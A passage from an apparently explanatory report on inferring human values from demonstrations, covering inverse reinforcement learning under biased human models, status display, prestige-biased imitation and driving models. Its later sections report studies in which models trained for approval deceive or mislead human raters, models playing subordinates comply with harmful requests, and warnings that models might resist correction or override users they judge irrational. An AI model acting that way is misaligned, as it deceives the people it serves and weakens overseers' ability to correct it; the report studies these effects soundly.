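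Other errors can do great damage even when tiny. Skalse and Abate prove that for a wide class of demonstrator models, including Boltzmann choice, an arbitrarily small error in the observed policy can produce a reward almost opposite to the true one. The reason is easiest to see with drivers who barely prefer one speed to another. Suppose one driver goes 50, 55 and 60 on 34%, 33% and 33% of drives, and another on 33%, 33% and 34%. It would take a very long log to tell the drivers apart, but the fitted rewards favour 50 for the first and 60 for the second, and the distance between those rewards is 0.87.

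The theorem is about guarantees that hold for every possible reward, so it is more worrying for nearly indifferent drivers than for most. For the driver in the running example, moving one percentage point of drives from 55 to 50 changes the fitted reward by less than 0.02.

Skalse and Abate's results about the discount rate, the factor that makes later rewards count for less, are harder to dismiss. If the assumed rate differs at all from the person's real one, the standard models cannot guarantee a distance below 0.5. A reward function can include a bonus for entering a situation and a penalty for leaving it. At the right discount rate these cancel out, so they don't affect behaviour and the learner can't detect them. If the penalty is 1,000 and the two cancel at a rate of 0.90, a machine that plans with 0.91 is left with a discrepancy of 10 at every step, which would outweigh ordinary rewards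 of 1 or 2. Similar problems arise if the engineer is slightly wrong about how actions change the situation.

Skalse and Abate acknowledge that an engineer could exclude such rewards by allowing only certain kinds of reward, but the engineer has to be sure that the true reward is still among them. Their *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) combines these results with an analysis of how ambiguous the reward is when the model is correct.

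Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic. They also prove that a small error in the demonstrator model can ruin the inference, but their example requires a person who behaves oddly at exactly the recorded actions. Under a smoothness condition called strong log-concavity, they show that the expected squared error in the reward is at most a constant times the average error in the demonstrator model, so better models of people lead to better inferred rewards.

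Their experiments support this. They simulated demonstrators who were short-sighted, who overestimated their control over events or who were still learning, and the error in the inferred reward grew gradually with the bias. They also recorded 10 people landing a simulated spacecraft. The people tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. A learner that assumed near-perfect piloting inaccurately estimated where they were trying to land, and its estimate improved steadily as its model of the pilots came closer to how they actually flew.

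Skalse and Abate object that Hong and colleagues assume a single reward fits best, which is rarely true in practice, and that their measure of error can be small even when two rewards are opposites. Hong and colleagues' experiments also left only one number unknown each time, such as the position of the landing pad. An engineer who already knows that the pilot wants to land, and only has to learn where, has made most of the necessary assumptions. Skalse and Abate's results are the better warning for an engineer who has to learn what the pilot cares about.

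### Trying to learn the biases from data

A learner could try to discover a demonstrator's bias instead of assuming a particular one. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues tested this on simulated demonstrators moving around 14-by-14 grids with rewards or penalties on seven squares. Some demonstrators planned perfectly. Others were short-sighted, gave in to nearby temptations, or misjudged risks. Each type also had a version that chose actions randomly, with probabilities set by the Boltzmann formula. The researchers trained a neural network to model how the demonstrators planned, then used it to infer the demonstrators' rewards.

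The theorem rules this out without further assumptions, so the researchers assumed that a demonstrator plans in the same way across similar tasks. They also either revealed the true rewards for 7,000 of the 8,000 demonstrations, or assumed that demonstrators were close to optimal and started the network from that assumption. The table gives the reward that a perfect planner would earn by pursuing the inferred goals, as a share of the maximum.

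| How the learner modelled the demonstrator | Average over 12 types | Perfect planner | Perfect planner with random choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network that assumed perfect planning | 67% | 87% | 9% |
| Network that assumed Boltzmann choice | 80% | 74% | 91% |
| Network that learned from tasks with known rewards | 90% | 87% | 91% |
| Network that learned from a near-optimal start | 86% | 89% | 91% |
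| Network that learned with no such start | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| Exact calculation with a fixed model | 72% | 98% | 9% |

Learning the demonstrator's biases worked better on average than assuming the wrong ones. But the network planned less accurately than an exact calculation, and Shah and colleagues conclude that this loss outweighed the gain from learning the biases. Exact calculation earned 98% of the possible reward when its fixed model suited the demonstrator, and 9% when it did not.

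The network that did not start near optimal illustrates the theorem. On new grids it predicted the perfect planner's actions 72% of the time, compared with 64% for the network that started near optimal, but the goals it inferred were almost useless. An engineer who chose between the two by how well they predicted behaviour would have picked the one that was worse at inferring goals.

In *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) instead took the reward as given and inferred what a driver overlooks. This matters for the speeding commuter, who may go 60 because they don't care about the limit or because they didn't notice the sign. In their simplified driving task, hitting a traffic cone loses 10 points, hitting a parked car loses 100, and ice may make the car slip sideways. They simulated 1,000 drivers with different tendencies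 to ignore cones, ice and parked cars, and recorded 125 trips by each.

They recovered the tendency to ignore cones more accurately than the tendency to ignore parked cars. In their model, drivers divide limited attention according to what is at stake, and a parked car matters so much that even a driver inclined to ignore it usually looks. The most dangerous biases can therefore be the hardest to detect from behavior. The method also requires knowing the reward, which IRL is supposed to find.

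### When mistakes are informative

A bias that the learner understands can make a person's values easier to infer. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated demonstrators with eight kinds of irrationality in small random decision problems with 64 possible rewards. The learner had 30 recorded steps and a correct model of the bias. For every kind of irrationality except a distorted sense of gains and losses, there was some strength of the bias at which the learner learned more about the reward than it did from a perfectly rational demonstrator.

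In Chan and colleagues' driving example, a far-sighted driver merges between two cars whether or not they like speed, because merging is the best plan either way. A short-sighted driver swerves off the road to overtake if they badly want to go fast, and merges normally otherwise. The researchers measured the learner's uncertainty about which of four possible rewards the driver had. Watching a driver who planned seven steps ahead reduced it only from 1.386 to 1.383, while watching one who planned three steps ahead reduced it to 0.690.

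The benefit disappears if the learner treats a systematic bias as random noise. In the simulations, a learner that did this could do worse than one that ignored the behaviour and kept its initial guess. Knowing the kind of bias but not its exact strength was enough in many cases, and even assuming the wrong version of short-sightedness worked better than assuming noise.

Chan and colleagues used simulations because nobody has a list of people's true rewards to check against. If researchers asked people for their rewards, they would have to decide how far to trust the answers, and if they inferred the rewards from behaviour, they would need the very model they were testing. The simulations show how much a correct model of human bias would help, but they can't provide that model.

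People who are still learning a task also make regular mistakes. Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, describe a person with two buttons, one that usually gives an apple and one that usually gives a banana. Suppose each button instead gives either fruit half the time. Someone who knows this has no reason to prefer a button, so their choices reveal nothing about which fruit they like. But a beginner who gets an apple and presses the same button again probably likes apples. Similarly, a new resident who tries driving at 60, has a fright and settles at 50 reveals more than a neighbour who has always driven at 50.

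Giles and Chan also simulated learners on a 5-by-5 grid with 25 possible rewards, so a blind guess gives the true reward a probability of 4%. After 181 attempts at the task, learners had barely improved on that if they mistook a demonstrator who was still learning for a settled one, or the reverse. A learner that knew the demonstrator was improving, but was wrong about how, gave the true reward a probability of at least 20% across a wide range of errors in one typical case. Beginners were more informative than settled demonstrators only when both chose fairly erratically.

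*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) adds guarantees about what an observer can infer from a person who is still learning. If the observer knows only that the person's average shortfall from the best choice shrinks towards zero, the observer can find the best action by copying the person's latest one. But no method can then reliably determine how much better that action is than the alternatives. If the person's choices instead settle into Boltzmann choice, the observer can recover the sizes of the rewards from how often the person chooses each option. Occasional worse choices make this possible, since someone who always goes 50 gives no hint of how much they would mind going 55.

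Understanding a bias also helps an engineer decide which records to discount. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), a paper about training AI on people's feedback, criticises methods that trust people less whenever a bias is likely, because these methods also discount the answers of people who avoided the bias. An engineer who thinks tailgaters make the driver speed could discount every drive with a tailgater, but the drives on which the driver still kept to 50 are arguably the best evidence in the log. The engineer can only treat those drives as showing what the driver really wants, though, if they already believe that speeding is the mistake.

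### Biases learned as if they were values

Gorman and Armstrong argue that a system trained on behaviour can mistake people's irrationalities for values and then optimise for them. They illustrate the damage with a simulated service that recommends one video a day from 1,000 and aims only to have the user watch it to the end. Each video has five features that people may truly enjoy, such as the genre, and five that exploit weaknesses, such as cliffhangers. The chance that a user finishes a video is

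exp(−d² − e²)

where d is the distance between the video and the user's preferences, and e is the distance between the video's tricks and the user's weaknesses. The user gains 10 − 100d² from watching, compared with doing something else, so the tricks affect what users watch but not how much they benefit.

| Recommender | Videos watched to the end | Average benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Knows preferences and weaknesses, maximises viewing | 77% | about −2.4 |
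| Knows preferences, picks the video the user would most enjoy | 46% | about +3 |

A system that started with only the users' preferences did less harm at first, but the harm grew as it gradually learned their weaknesses by watching them. A system that started with only their weaknesses improved as it learned their preferences, though it still left users worse off than if they had done something else. Both were becoming more like the recommender in the top row.

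The exact figures mean little, because Gorman and Armstrong chose the formulas and gave tricks as much influence as real enjoyment. But the model shows that behaviour can improve by the system's measure while the user ends up worse off. Gorman and Armstrong also cite an experiment with real users in which some clicks came from people who were struggling to find what they wanted. A system that counted those clicks as approval would make its pages harder to use.

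From this they conclude that machines should learn people's values directly, instead of learning their biases and inferring the values from those. *AIs should learn human preferences, not biases* (Armstrong, 2022) adds that the preferences should come "labelled as preferences". This seems to conflict with Chan and colleagues' finding that knowing a person's biases makes their values easier to infer, but the difference lies in how the machine uses that knowledge. A car designed to serve its driver can use a model of the driver's habits to work out what the driver wants despite them, while an app that earns money from time on the road could use the same model to keep the driver out longer.

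Armstrong and Mindermann point out that a machine that is sure a person is irrational has a reason to take control away from them. A car that refuses to exceed 50 is helping if the commuter wants to obey the limit and speeds only from habit, but it is overriding a choice if the commuter really prefers 55. The log is identical in both cases, so the labels that Armstrong asks for have to come from somewhere else, such as what the driver says.

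## Status-seeking conduct and who imitates it

The driver may speed partly to impress passengers. Someone who usually drives at 55 alone might go 60 with a colleague in the car, because driving fast looks confident. Status-oriented behaviour is conduct whose aim or effect is to raise or signal a person's standing. A machine that learns from demonstrations has trouble with it, because a log of speeds doesn't show how much of the speed was meant to impress the passenger. Status-oriented behaviour by people with high standing also spreads, because others tend to copy them.

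### Why people copy the respected

Prestige-biased learning is the human tendency to choose whom to copy by the respect others show them. Joseph Henrich and Francisco Gil-White proposed an evolutionary explanation in *The evolution of prestige* (2001). Skill is often hard to judge directly. For example, a hunter who goes after large, scattered game may come home with nothing through bad luck. A newcomer can save effort by noticing whom others watch, imitate and defer to, since the people paying this attention have probably already looked for the best hunter. On this account, natural selection favoured people who copied this way. It also favoured those who flattered the person they copied, because flattery kept them close enough to learn more.

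*Prestige-biased social learning* (Jiménez and Mesoudi, 2019) reviews two decades of work on prestige theory and stresses its distinction between prestige and dominance. People defer to a dominant person out of fear, but defer freely to a prestigious one in exchange for access to what that person knows.

A learner who can't judge a skill probably can't tell which of the expert's habits produce it, and may copy useful and useless habits together. When an adult shows preschoolers how to open a puzzle box, the children tend to repeat even the actions that obviously do nothing, according to *Give as I give* (Blake, Corbit and colleagues, 2016). Henrich and Gil-White also expected prestigious people to be influential outside their own field, although Jiménez and Mesoudi point out that the same article elsewhere treats prestige as specific to a field.

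Copying respected people works only if they tend to be more skilled, and the evidence for that is mixed. Jiménez and Mesoudi describe a study of the Hadza, hunter-gatherers in Tanzania, in which men with better reputations as hunters shot more accurately, pulled stronger bows and knew more animal calls, though their eyesight was no better. Among the Tsimane of the Bolivian Amazon, one team found no link between a man's standing and his knowledge of medicinal plants. But that team had asked villagers to name "important" men, and 72% of the nominations went to people with formal positions. A second team found that good Tsimane hunters still earned respect even though hunting was losing its importance, so respect can apparently outlast the usefulness of the skill that earned it. The same team found that schooling and fluent Spanish predicted who had influence at village meetings.

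### Children and the adults whom others watch

Chudek, Heller and colleagues (2012), in *Prestige-biased cultural learning*, tested whether three- and four-year-olds prefer to copy people whom others pay attention to. In the first study, 23 children saw a video of two adults playing with a toy in different ways on opposite sides of a room. Two bystanders came in, stood between the adults and watched only one for ten seconds, without praising either. The adults then appeared separately and made opposite choices, such as using balls or blocks with a new toy, or drinking blue or yellow water. When the children faced the same choices, their odds of copying an adult were 2.4 times as high if the bystanders had watched that adult (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 4.6). The estimate is rough because the study had so few children.

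The second study tested whether the effect carries over from one kind of activity to another. Forty-eight children saw three bystanders watch one of two women while the women either used objects or chose food and drink. The children copied the watched woman about 69% of the time when the test involved the same kind of activity, but about 52% of the time, close to chance, when it involved the other kind. The strong version of whole-bundle copying therefore fails here, since the children did not copy everything the watched woman did.

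However, such selectivity would not help much when the showing off is part of the task itself. A learner who copies only an admired driver's driving still copies the showy overtaking.

The children also couldn't explain their choices. When Chudek and colleagues asked whom the bystanders had been looking at, only 22 of the 48 picked one of the women, and 12 of those picked the right one. The children didn't prefer the watched woman as a playmate either. If adults are like this, asking experts where they got their habits won't reveal which ones they copied from someone they admired.

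### What adults preach and what they practise

Children often see adults say one thing and do another, so psychologists have tested which they follow. In *Actions Speak Louder Than Words*, Bryan (1968) had 91 children watch an adult who could donate gift certificates to the needy. The adult either donated or refused, and also urged charity, recommended greed or made neutral conversation. The children were then left alone with certificates they had won in a bowling game. Whether they donated depended on what the adult had done, not said, and a mismatch between the two had no additional effect. The amount they gave did not differ significantly between groups. With about 15 children for each of the six combinations of word and deed, the study could easily have missed a modest effect of preaching.

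Bryan and Nancy Walbek also reported in 1970 that practice affected donations but preaching did not. According to Florida Tech's *Children & Generosity*, J. P. Rushton then compared the immediate and long-term effects of both on 140 children aged 7 to 11 and again found preaching less effective.

Words had more influence in an experiment about rules, *Preaching and Practicing* (Rosenhan, Frederick and Burrowes, 1967). An adult taught children a strict or lenient standard for rewarding themselves, and followed a strict or lenient one. Both the teaching and the example influenced the children, but the teaching clearly had more influence. Children kept to the strict standard best when the adult both taught and followed it. They broke rules most after seeing a self-indulgent adult. The result may differ from Bryan's because Bryan's adult recommended an optional kindness, whereas this adult taught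 the child how to behave in the task.

Blake and colleagues later ran an experiment without the preaching, testing 163 children in Boston and 154 in villages in south-east India, all aged between 3 and 8. Each parent had ten sweets and, following private instructions, gave away either nine or one while the child watched. In a control group, the parent decided behind a screen. Each child then divided ten sweets where nobody could see.

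| Children's choice | Boston | Indian villages |
|---|---|---|
| Gave exactly one after seeing a stingy parent | 25% | 43% |
| Gave exactly one in the control group | 2% | 0% |
| Gave more than half after seeing a generous parent | 7% | 43% |
| Gave more than half in the control group | 8% | 7% |

Children copied stinginess in both places, but they copied generosity only in India, and only from about the age of five. *The role of social motivation in sharing and fairness* reports a similar asymmetry. Typically developing participants in its comparison group gave less than usual after seeing someone act selfishly, but they did not give more after seeing someone act generously. People may copy an adult's bad behavior more readily than the adult's good behavior when the bad behavior also suits them. Blake and colleagues mention one older experiment in which American children did give more than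 half, after the generous adult had repeatedly told them that they should.

At home, unlike in the laboratory, what parents say about giving may influence children more than whether the parents give. Ottoni-Wilhelm, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Raising Charitable Children*, used a national survey that followed American families over several years. They compared changes in the same child over time, and changes between siblings, to reduce the risk of mistaking the influence of a generous family for the effect of parents' teaching. Under the assumptions they find most reasonable, talking to children about giving raised the probability that they gave by at least 13 percentage points. Whether the parents themselves gave made no detectable difference, except among girls who were not African-American. The estimate depends on assumptions about how parents respond to changes in their children,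 so it is less secure than one from a randomised experiment. The difference from the laboratory result may arise because the child in Bryan's experiment watches the donation, while parents at home may give by bank transfer, which their children don't see and so can't copy.

These children heard the adult's words and gave them more or less weight, whereas a basic behavioural clone never receives them.

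### How much people change when watched

Display is a problem because people change their conduct for an audience. Hospital staff clean their hands differently when they know they are being observed, and young children share differently when watched. Fujii, Takagishi and colleagues (2015), in *The Effect of Direct and Indirect Monitoring on Generosity Among Preschoolers*, had 42 five-year-olds divide a reward with someone else. The children gave more when the experimenter was watching than when a computer screen showed a picture of flowers. A picture of staring eyes did not have this effect, which suggests that the children cared about an actual person's reaction.

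What the audience can see also matters. *Young Children Are More Generous When Others Are Aware of Their Actions* distinguishes between having an audience and the audience knowing what the person did. A donor gains no extra status by giving £50 instead of £5 if onlookers see only a sealed envelope. The paper cites Andreoni and Petrie, who found that people gave more when more information about their donations became public.

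Other adults have shown no effect. In *Green when seen?*, a study of environmental behaviour, participants could donate up to €2 of their fee to an environmental organisation. They gave an average of €0.51 when another participant could observe them and €0.52 when no other participant could. The study was a registered report, which a journal reviews before the researchers have results, so selective publication is a less likely explanation for the null finding. Showing off probably depends on who is watching and whether their opinion matters, and participants may not have cared about impressing a stranger in a laboratory.

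Some adults change their behavior for those who might learn from it. *Learned Generosity?* describes a field experiment with nearly 150 children aged 3 to 5 and their parents, conducted partly to find out whether parents model generosity for their children. When the researchers gave parents information designed to test this, fathers shared more, and so did parents whose children were already generous. The children mostly moved their choices towards the adult's. But parents' and children's generosity did not correlate when the researchers measured them independently, so a parent's behavior in front of a child in one session is not a good guide to what the child has learned at home.

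These experiments also show that a display is not always worse than the conduct it replaces. The audience made the preschoolers more generous, and the driver could keep to 50 if the passenger were a police officer instead of a colleague.

### The driver with a colleague in the car

None of the experiments cited here trained a machine on watched and unwatched demonstrations and compared the results. But we can still deduce how each method would handle a status display from how the method works.

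Suppose the driver on the 50 km/h road takes a colleague along on 40% of drives and drives alone on the rest. The figures below are invented, but combined they match the earlier log.

| Drives | At 50 km/h | At 55 km/h | At 60 km/h | Over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone (60% of drives) | 30% | 60% | 10% | 70% |
| With the colleague (40% of drives) | 5% | 35% | 60% | 95% |
| All drives | 20% | 50% | 30% | 80% |

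If the log records whether there is a passenger, a clone trained with the cross-entropy loss learns to go 60 on 60% of drives with a passenger and on 10% without one, so it reproduces the driver's showing off. If the log omits this, the clone goes 60 on 30% of drives whether or not there is a passenger.

Which clone is better depends on the job. In a robotaxi, which nearly always has a passenger, leaving the passenger out of the log cuts the share of trips driven at 60 from 60% to 30%. In an empty delivery van, it raises that share from 10% to 30%. Both clones have an overall carry-over of 1 if the machine carries a passenger as often as the driver did. On drives without a passenger, however, the clone trained without passenger data breaks the limit 80% of the time, compared with the driver's 70%, a carry-over of 1.14.

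If the clones instead always take the most likely action, the clone with the passenger as an input drives at 60 whenever a passenger is present and at 55 otherwise. The clone without that input always drives at 55 and never reproduces the display, because the display appears in a minority of the pooled log.

An engineer who has recorded whether a passenger was present can set the clone's passenger input to "empty" on every drive, much as Dziwniel and Lu set their chess model's input to indicate that the player had plenty of time. The share of drives at 60 then falls to 10%, but the car still breaks the limit on 70% of drives, since most of this driver's speeding was never meant to impress a passenger. This method also requires unwatched drives in the log. If the driver performs for the recording device, or for whoever will review the footage, every demonstration has an audience and the clone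 has no unwatched behaviour to learn from.

### A status term in the reward

IRL can go wrong in an additional way, because it has to fit a reward that explains the fast drives. Without a feature for the passenger, the rewards fitted with Boltzmann choice are the same as before, and they imply that driving the commute at 60 is better than driving it at 50. This happens because the model can explain the drives at 60 only through the reward for the task.

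The engineer could add a term that counts only when someone is in the passenger seat:

R(speed, passenger) = task(speed) + passenger × status(speed)

Here "passenger" is 1 when the colleague is in the car and 0 otherwise. The table below gives the rewards fitted separately to each kind of drive, with the reward for 50 km/h set to 0 in each column.

| Speed | Task reward without a status term | Task reward with a status term | Status reward |
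|---|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 55 km/h | 0.92 | 0.69 | 1.25 |
| 60 km/h | 0.41 | −1.10 | 3.58 |

Once the display has its own term, 60 becomes the worst speed for the task instead of the second best. This matters when the available speeds change. If a van's speed control allows only 50 or 60, a machine that optimises the first column chooses 60. One that optimises the second chooses 50, which the driver, when alone, chose three times as often as 60. With all three speeds available, both columns favour 55, so a status term doesn't by itself produce a car that obeys the limit.

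The engineer labeled the last column "status," but we can tell from the numbers only that the driver goes faster with the colleague in the car, not why. The driver may want to impress the colleague, or may be hurrying because the colleague has a train to catch. In the second case the extra speed is part of the task and should be kept. Telling values from habits poses the same problem. Recording more kinds of passenger might help. If the driver speeds up for a colleague but not for a sister with the same train to catch, the train is probably not the reason.

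Dropping the status term is also a mistake when the audience improves conduct. If the passenger is a driving examiner and the driver keeps to 50 throughout the test, the "display" matches what the driver says, and a machine without the status term would lose that conduct. The same would happen to a hospital robot trained on nurses who clean their hands more often when observed. An engineer has to decide which parts of the display are worth keeping.

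### Why admired people fill the datasets

Display may also be over-represented because of whose conduct gets recorded. A company that wants demonstrations of good driving, surgery or writing can choose experts by their results, as chess servers rate players by the games they win, or by their reputation. If it chooses by reputation, its demonstrations will reflect people's mistakes about whom to respect. Public recordings have a similar bias, since admired people are filmed and copied more often.

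To illustrate how large the effect could be, suppose that ten of 100 drivers are admired. The admired drivers show off on 60% of their drives and the others on 10%, so the average driver shows off on 15%. If each admired driver supplies ten times as many recordings as each of the others, the admired ten contribute 100 of every 190 recordings. A clone that samples from the pooled log then shows off on 36% of drives. The clone matches the log exactly, and its carry-over is 1 if all the drivers disapprove of showing off, but it shows off 2.4 times as often as the average driver.

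Prestige-biased learning can spread status-seeking habits before any demonstrations are recorded. If ninety drivers have each picked up one-handed steering from ten drivers they admire, the habit appears throughout the data, often in people who no longer do it to impress anyone. Filtering out drives with an audience would not remove it. A vote among drivers would not remove it either, because people who copied the same person no longer make independent errors.

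Each recording counts equally unless the training gives admired people extra weight. With equal weighting, a clone's prestige bias comes entirely from how people behaved and how others selected the recordings.

### Envy and pride

Some status-seeking concerns a person's position relative to someone else. The computer scientist Stuart Russell treats envy and pride in this way in *Human Compatible* (2019). Let wA be Alice's own well-being, apart from any feelings about other people, and wB be Bob's. Alice's overall utility is

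U = wA + C·wB − E·(wB − wA) + P·(wA − wB)

C is how much Alice cares about Bob, E is how much she minds Bob being ahead of her, and P is how much she enjoys being ahead of Bob. Collecting the terms gives

U = (1 + E + P)·wA + (C − E − P)·wB

If envy and pride together outweigh caring, the coefficient on Bob's well-being is negative. Alice is then better off when Bob is worse off, even if nothing in her own life changes. Suppose C is 0.2, E is 0.2 and P is 0.1. Alice's utility is then 1.3 wA − 0.1 wB, and a machine that served only Alice could raise her utility by making Bob's life worse. Russell observes that envy and pride work mathematically just like sadism here. He is ready to have machines disregard outright sadism, but finds envy and pride harder to dismiss because they are so common.

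In this formula, only the combined number C − E − P affects what Alice does for Bob, so IRL can't infer from her choices how that number divides into affection and rivalry. If C is 0.3 and E and P add up to 0.3, they cancel, and Alice behaves exactly like someone indifferent to Bob. The weight that Oliveira and colleagues inferred on another chef's onions would be a net figure of this kind. A person who says "I want my colleagues to do well" could be describing C truthfully, even though E and P also affect how they act.

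A reward function without terms for other people can't represent status-seeking. If Alice buys a faster car to stay ahead of Bob, IRL with features for price, comfort and speed will infer that she likes speed, and the machine may keep recommending faster cars after Bob has moved away. Whether a machine should help her stay ahead of Bob is a separate question, which this report discusses with the use of statements.

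### Language models given a rank

Researchers have begun to look for status effects among language models, which learn from text full of bosses, experts and trainees. *Status Hierarchies in Language Models* (Barkett, 2026) adapted a 1972 sociology experiment in which people made a judgement, saw a partner's answer and could then change their own. Two separately run models each rated how positive a film review was. Barkett then told each model its partner's status and rating, let it revise its own rating, and counted how often a model moved its rating towards its partner's.

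Barkett first paired two copies of GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model from 2025, and introduced one as "senior expert and team leader" and the other as "junior trainee". The junior moved towards its partner in 59% of trials and the senior in 24%. Barkett then paired GPT-4.1 nano with the older and weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo, which moved towards its partner in 78% of trials whatever its title.

| GPT-4.1 nano's partner | Gave way as senior | Gave way as junior |
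|---|---|---|
| A copy of itself | 24% | 59% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 37% | about 75% |

Barkett concludes that differences in capability outweigh titles, since the title made no difference to the weaker model and the two models gave way about equally when the weaker one was senior. The table suggests a simpler reading, that the two models differ in how much they respond to titles. GPT-4.1 nano's behaviour shifted by 35 to 38 percentage points with its title in both pairings, while GPT-3.5 Turbo hardly reacted to titles and changed its answers readily whatever its title. Two models are too few to tell whether capability explains the difference.

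A trainee may give way to a senior expert for the sake of accuracy rather than as a social reflex. If experts are usually right, a trainee who wants an accurate rating should move towards the expert's answer. Barkett warns that status-seeking models might deceive others or resist correction, but neither model in the experiment could gain or lose rank, so the results can't show whether either would have sought status.

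A second study, described in Science News' *AI may respond differently to bosses and subordinates*, used longer conversations and more models. Researchers including Anvesh Rao Vijjini presented it in July 2026 at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. They cast models as principals and teachers, or managers and employees, and generated hundreds of conversations of 10 to 15 exchanges with each of six models, including versions of ChatGPT and Llama. Models playing subordinates were easier to persuade and more likely to comply with harmful requests than those playing superiors. They also used "we" and "our" less and matched their word choice more closely to the other speaker's, as lower-ranking people do. Some of the effects were subtle.

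Vijjini says the models are "simply copying" the dynamics of real conversations. That is plausible, particularly for the pronouns, which probably nobody trained into a model on purpose. But the roles in the prompt might also have worked as instructions, since a model asked to play an employee is following the prompt when it acts like one. Comparing finished models can't separate these explanations. A researcher would have to change the conversations in the training data and see whether the deference changed too.

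Science News also quotes Mario Giulianelli, a computational linguist not involved in the work, about a possibility closer to status-seeking. Among people, adopting a superior's vocabulary can help a subordinate influence the superior. Giulianelli would like to know whether one AI agent could persuade another in the same way.

### Models trained for approval

Seeking approval differs from seeking rank, and researchers have studied it by changing how models are trained. In *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), El and Zou trained language models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. Among their main results, sales rose 6.3% while deceptive marketing rose 14%, and social media engagement rose 7.5% while disinformation rose 188.6%, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. The audiences were also language models, so the effect sizes may not carry over to people.

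Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen and colleagues gave human raters only a few minutes to check each answer. Training made the models no better at the tasks, but better at convincing people that they were right. The share of wrong answers that raters accepted rose by 24 percentage points on questions about long passages and by 18 points on programming problems.

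Both experiments show that rewarding an audience's approval can make a model less truthful. They don't show that the model wants to be admired, or that it would compete with another model for status. They also provide little evidence about imitation, because the models were rewarded for approval rather than trained to imitate experts who sought it. A model trained to imitate a salesperson who exaggerates to please customers might well exaggerate too, but this would be a third route to the same behaviour and would need its own test.

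Researchers have shown that language models defer to an assigned rank, and that training models for approval can make them pursue approval at the expense of the truth. None of these experiments shows a model acquiring status-seeking from demonstrations. The finding that AI agents copy a teammate's cheating doesn't show this either, since they may copy the cheat because it works rather than for the status it brings.

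A direct test would be to train two copies of a model on recordings of the same experts doing the same tasks, one copy on recordings made with an audience and the other on recordings made without one. Both copies would then get a new task in which they could gain a higher rank by doing worse work. If the copy trained on watched experts chose the higher rank more often, and that kind of rank had never appeared in the recordings, it would have learned more than showy habits.

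## Evidence from cars trained on human driving

Driving is a convenient subject for studying the gap between what people say and what they do. Signs give the speed limit, recordings show how fast people drive, and a trained car's speed is easy to measure. It is harder to find out what drivers want from a car, partly because many of them don't know how they drive.

### The driving style people prefer

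In *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018) tested the common assumption that a self-driving car should copy its owner's style. Fifteen students drove a 9.6-mile route in a simulator and were told to treat the speed limits as they usually would. The route had 14 tasks, such as changing lanes when the car ahead slowed down. In a later session, they were passengers while the simulator performed six of those tasks, which the researchers had combined into four tests.

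In each test the students rode in four cars. One reproduced their own earlier driving and another reproduced a different participant's. The researchers had recorded the other two themselves, one aggressive and one defensive. The students did not know that any of the cars drove like them. In pilot runs, people had recognised their own driving from quirks of the simulator's steering and brakes, so the researchers adjusted the controls, smoothed the recorded paths, changed the scenery and reordered the tasks.

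After each test, the students rated every car for comfort, safety, everyday use and similarity to their own driving. Basu and colleagues also gave each style a defensiveness score, which averaged measures such as the gap to the car in front, the braking distance before a junction and the speed through a turn.

On average, the students preferred a more defensive style than their own (p = 0.012). The defensiveness of their preferred style correlated strongly (0.86) with that of the style they thought was their own, but the style they thought was their own correlated only weakly (0.40) with how they had actually driven. In each test, 80% to 93% preferred the car they thought drove most like them, while 46% to 67% failed to identify the car that actually drove most like them. One student said of a car copying the student's own driving that "we gave a lot of room, more than I would have probably".

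People like these might sincerely say "I want the car to drive like me." But if an engineer built a car that cloned their actual driving, many of them would find it too aggressive. The statement is a fair guide to what they want only if "like me" means how they think they drive.

In the same interview, the students rated how much they liked each car and how similar it was to their own driving, so the correlation of 0.86 could also be because they liked a ride first and then claimed it as their own style. Basu and colleagues see a practical advantage in this, since owners would probably accept a car that drives in their preferred style as driving like them.

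Being a passenger may also change what people want. Basu and colleagues cite earlier research in which people preferred lower speeds when they were not in control. A student may like to drive briskly but prefer a gentle ride as a passenger. The recordings would then show what the student wants as a driver rather than as a passenger, just as recordings of the parent who speeds only when alone would show the wrong role.

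The study is small, and its main result is less secure than the p-value indicates, because the statistical test treats about 60 comparisons from 15 people as if each came from a different person. The difference was significant in only two of the four tests. In one of the others, students on average preferred a slightly more aggressive style than their own, because several had driven more cautiously than the defensive car. Six of the 15 never preferred another style to their own. The simulator also didn't move, which may have made speeds harder to judge, and the students could choose among only four styles. The study didn't measure whether they kept to the speed limit, so it provides evidence about driving style but not about obeying the law.

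### A driving model trained on the Highway Code

In *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine-Tuning Vision–Language–Action Models with Symbolic Traffic Rules*, Dagda, Asodia and colleagues (2026) measured how well a cloned policy obeyed written rules before and after training it on those rules. Their demonstrator was a program driving in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. It followed a planned route, controlled its speed and reacted to red lights and obstacles ahead. The experiment can show whether imitation alone produces a law-abiding driver, but because the demonstrator wasn't human, it can't show whether a model picks up human hypocrisy.

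The researchers took a small model that accepts images and text and trained it to copy the program's throttle and steering in about 20,000 simulated scenes, with squared error as the loss. They also turned three parts of the UK Highway Code into automated checks. The table gives the model's score on each check, where 1 means it complied whenever the rule applied and −1 means it never did.

| Part of the Highway Code | What the check requires | After imitation | After training on the rules |
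|---|---|---|---|
| Safe speed | Stay below a speed set by the road layout, nearby people, weather and visibility | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Following distance | Leave enough room to stop, with more in bad conditions | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Priority of road users | Slow down when a pedestrian or cyclist has priority | −1.00 | 1.00 |

The cloned model never slowed down for people who had priority, yet its overall pass rate was 92.9%, presumably because few of the checks involved giving way. The demonstrator may have given it few examples of giving way to copy. Dagda and colleagues describe the demonstrator as a program that reacted to red lights and to obstacles ahead, which would not include someone waiting at the kerb.

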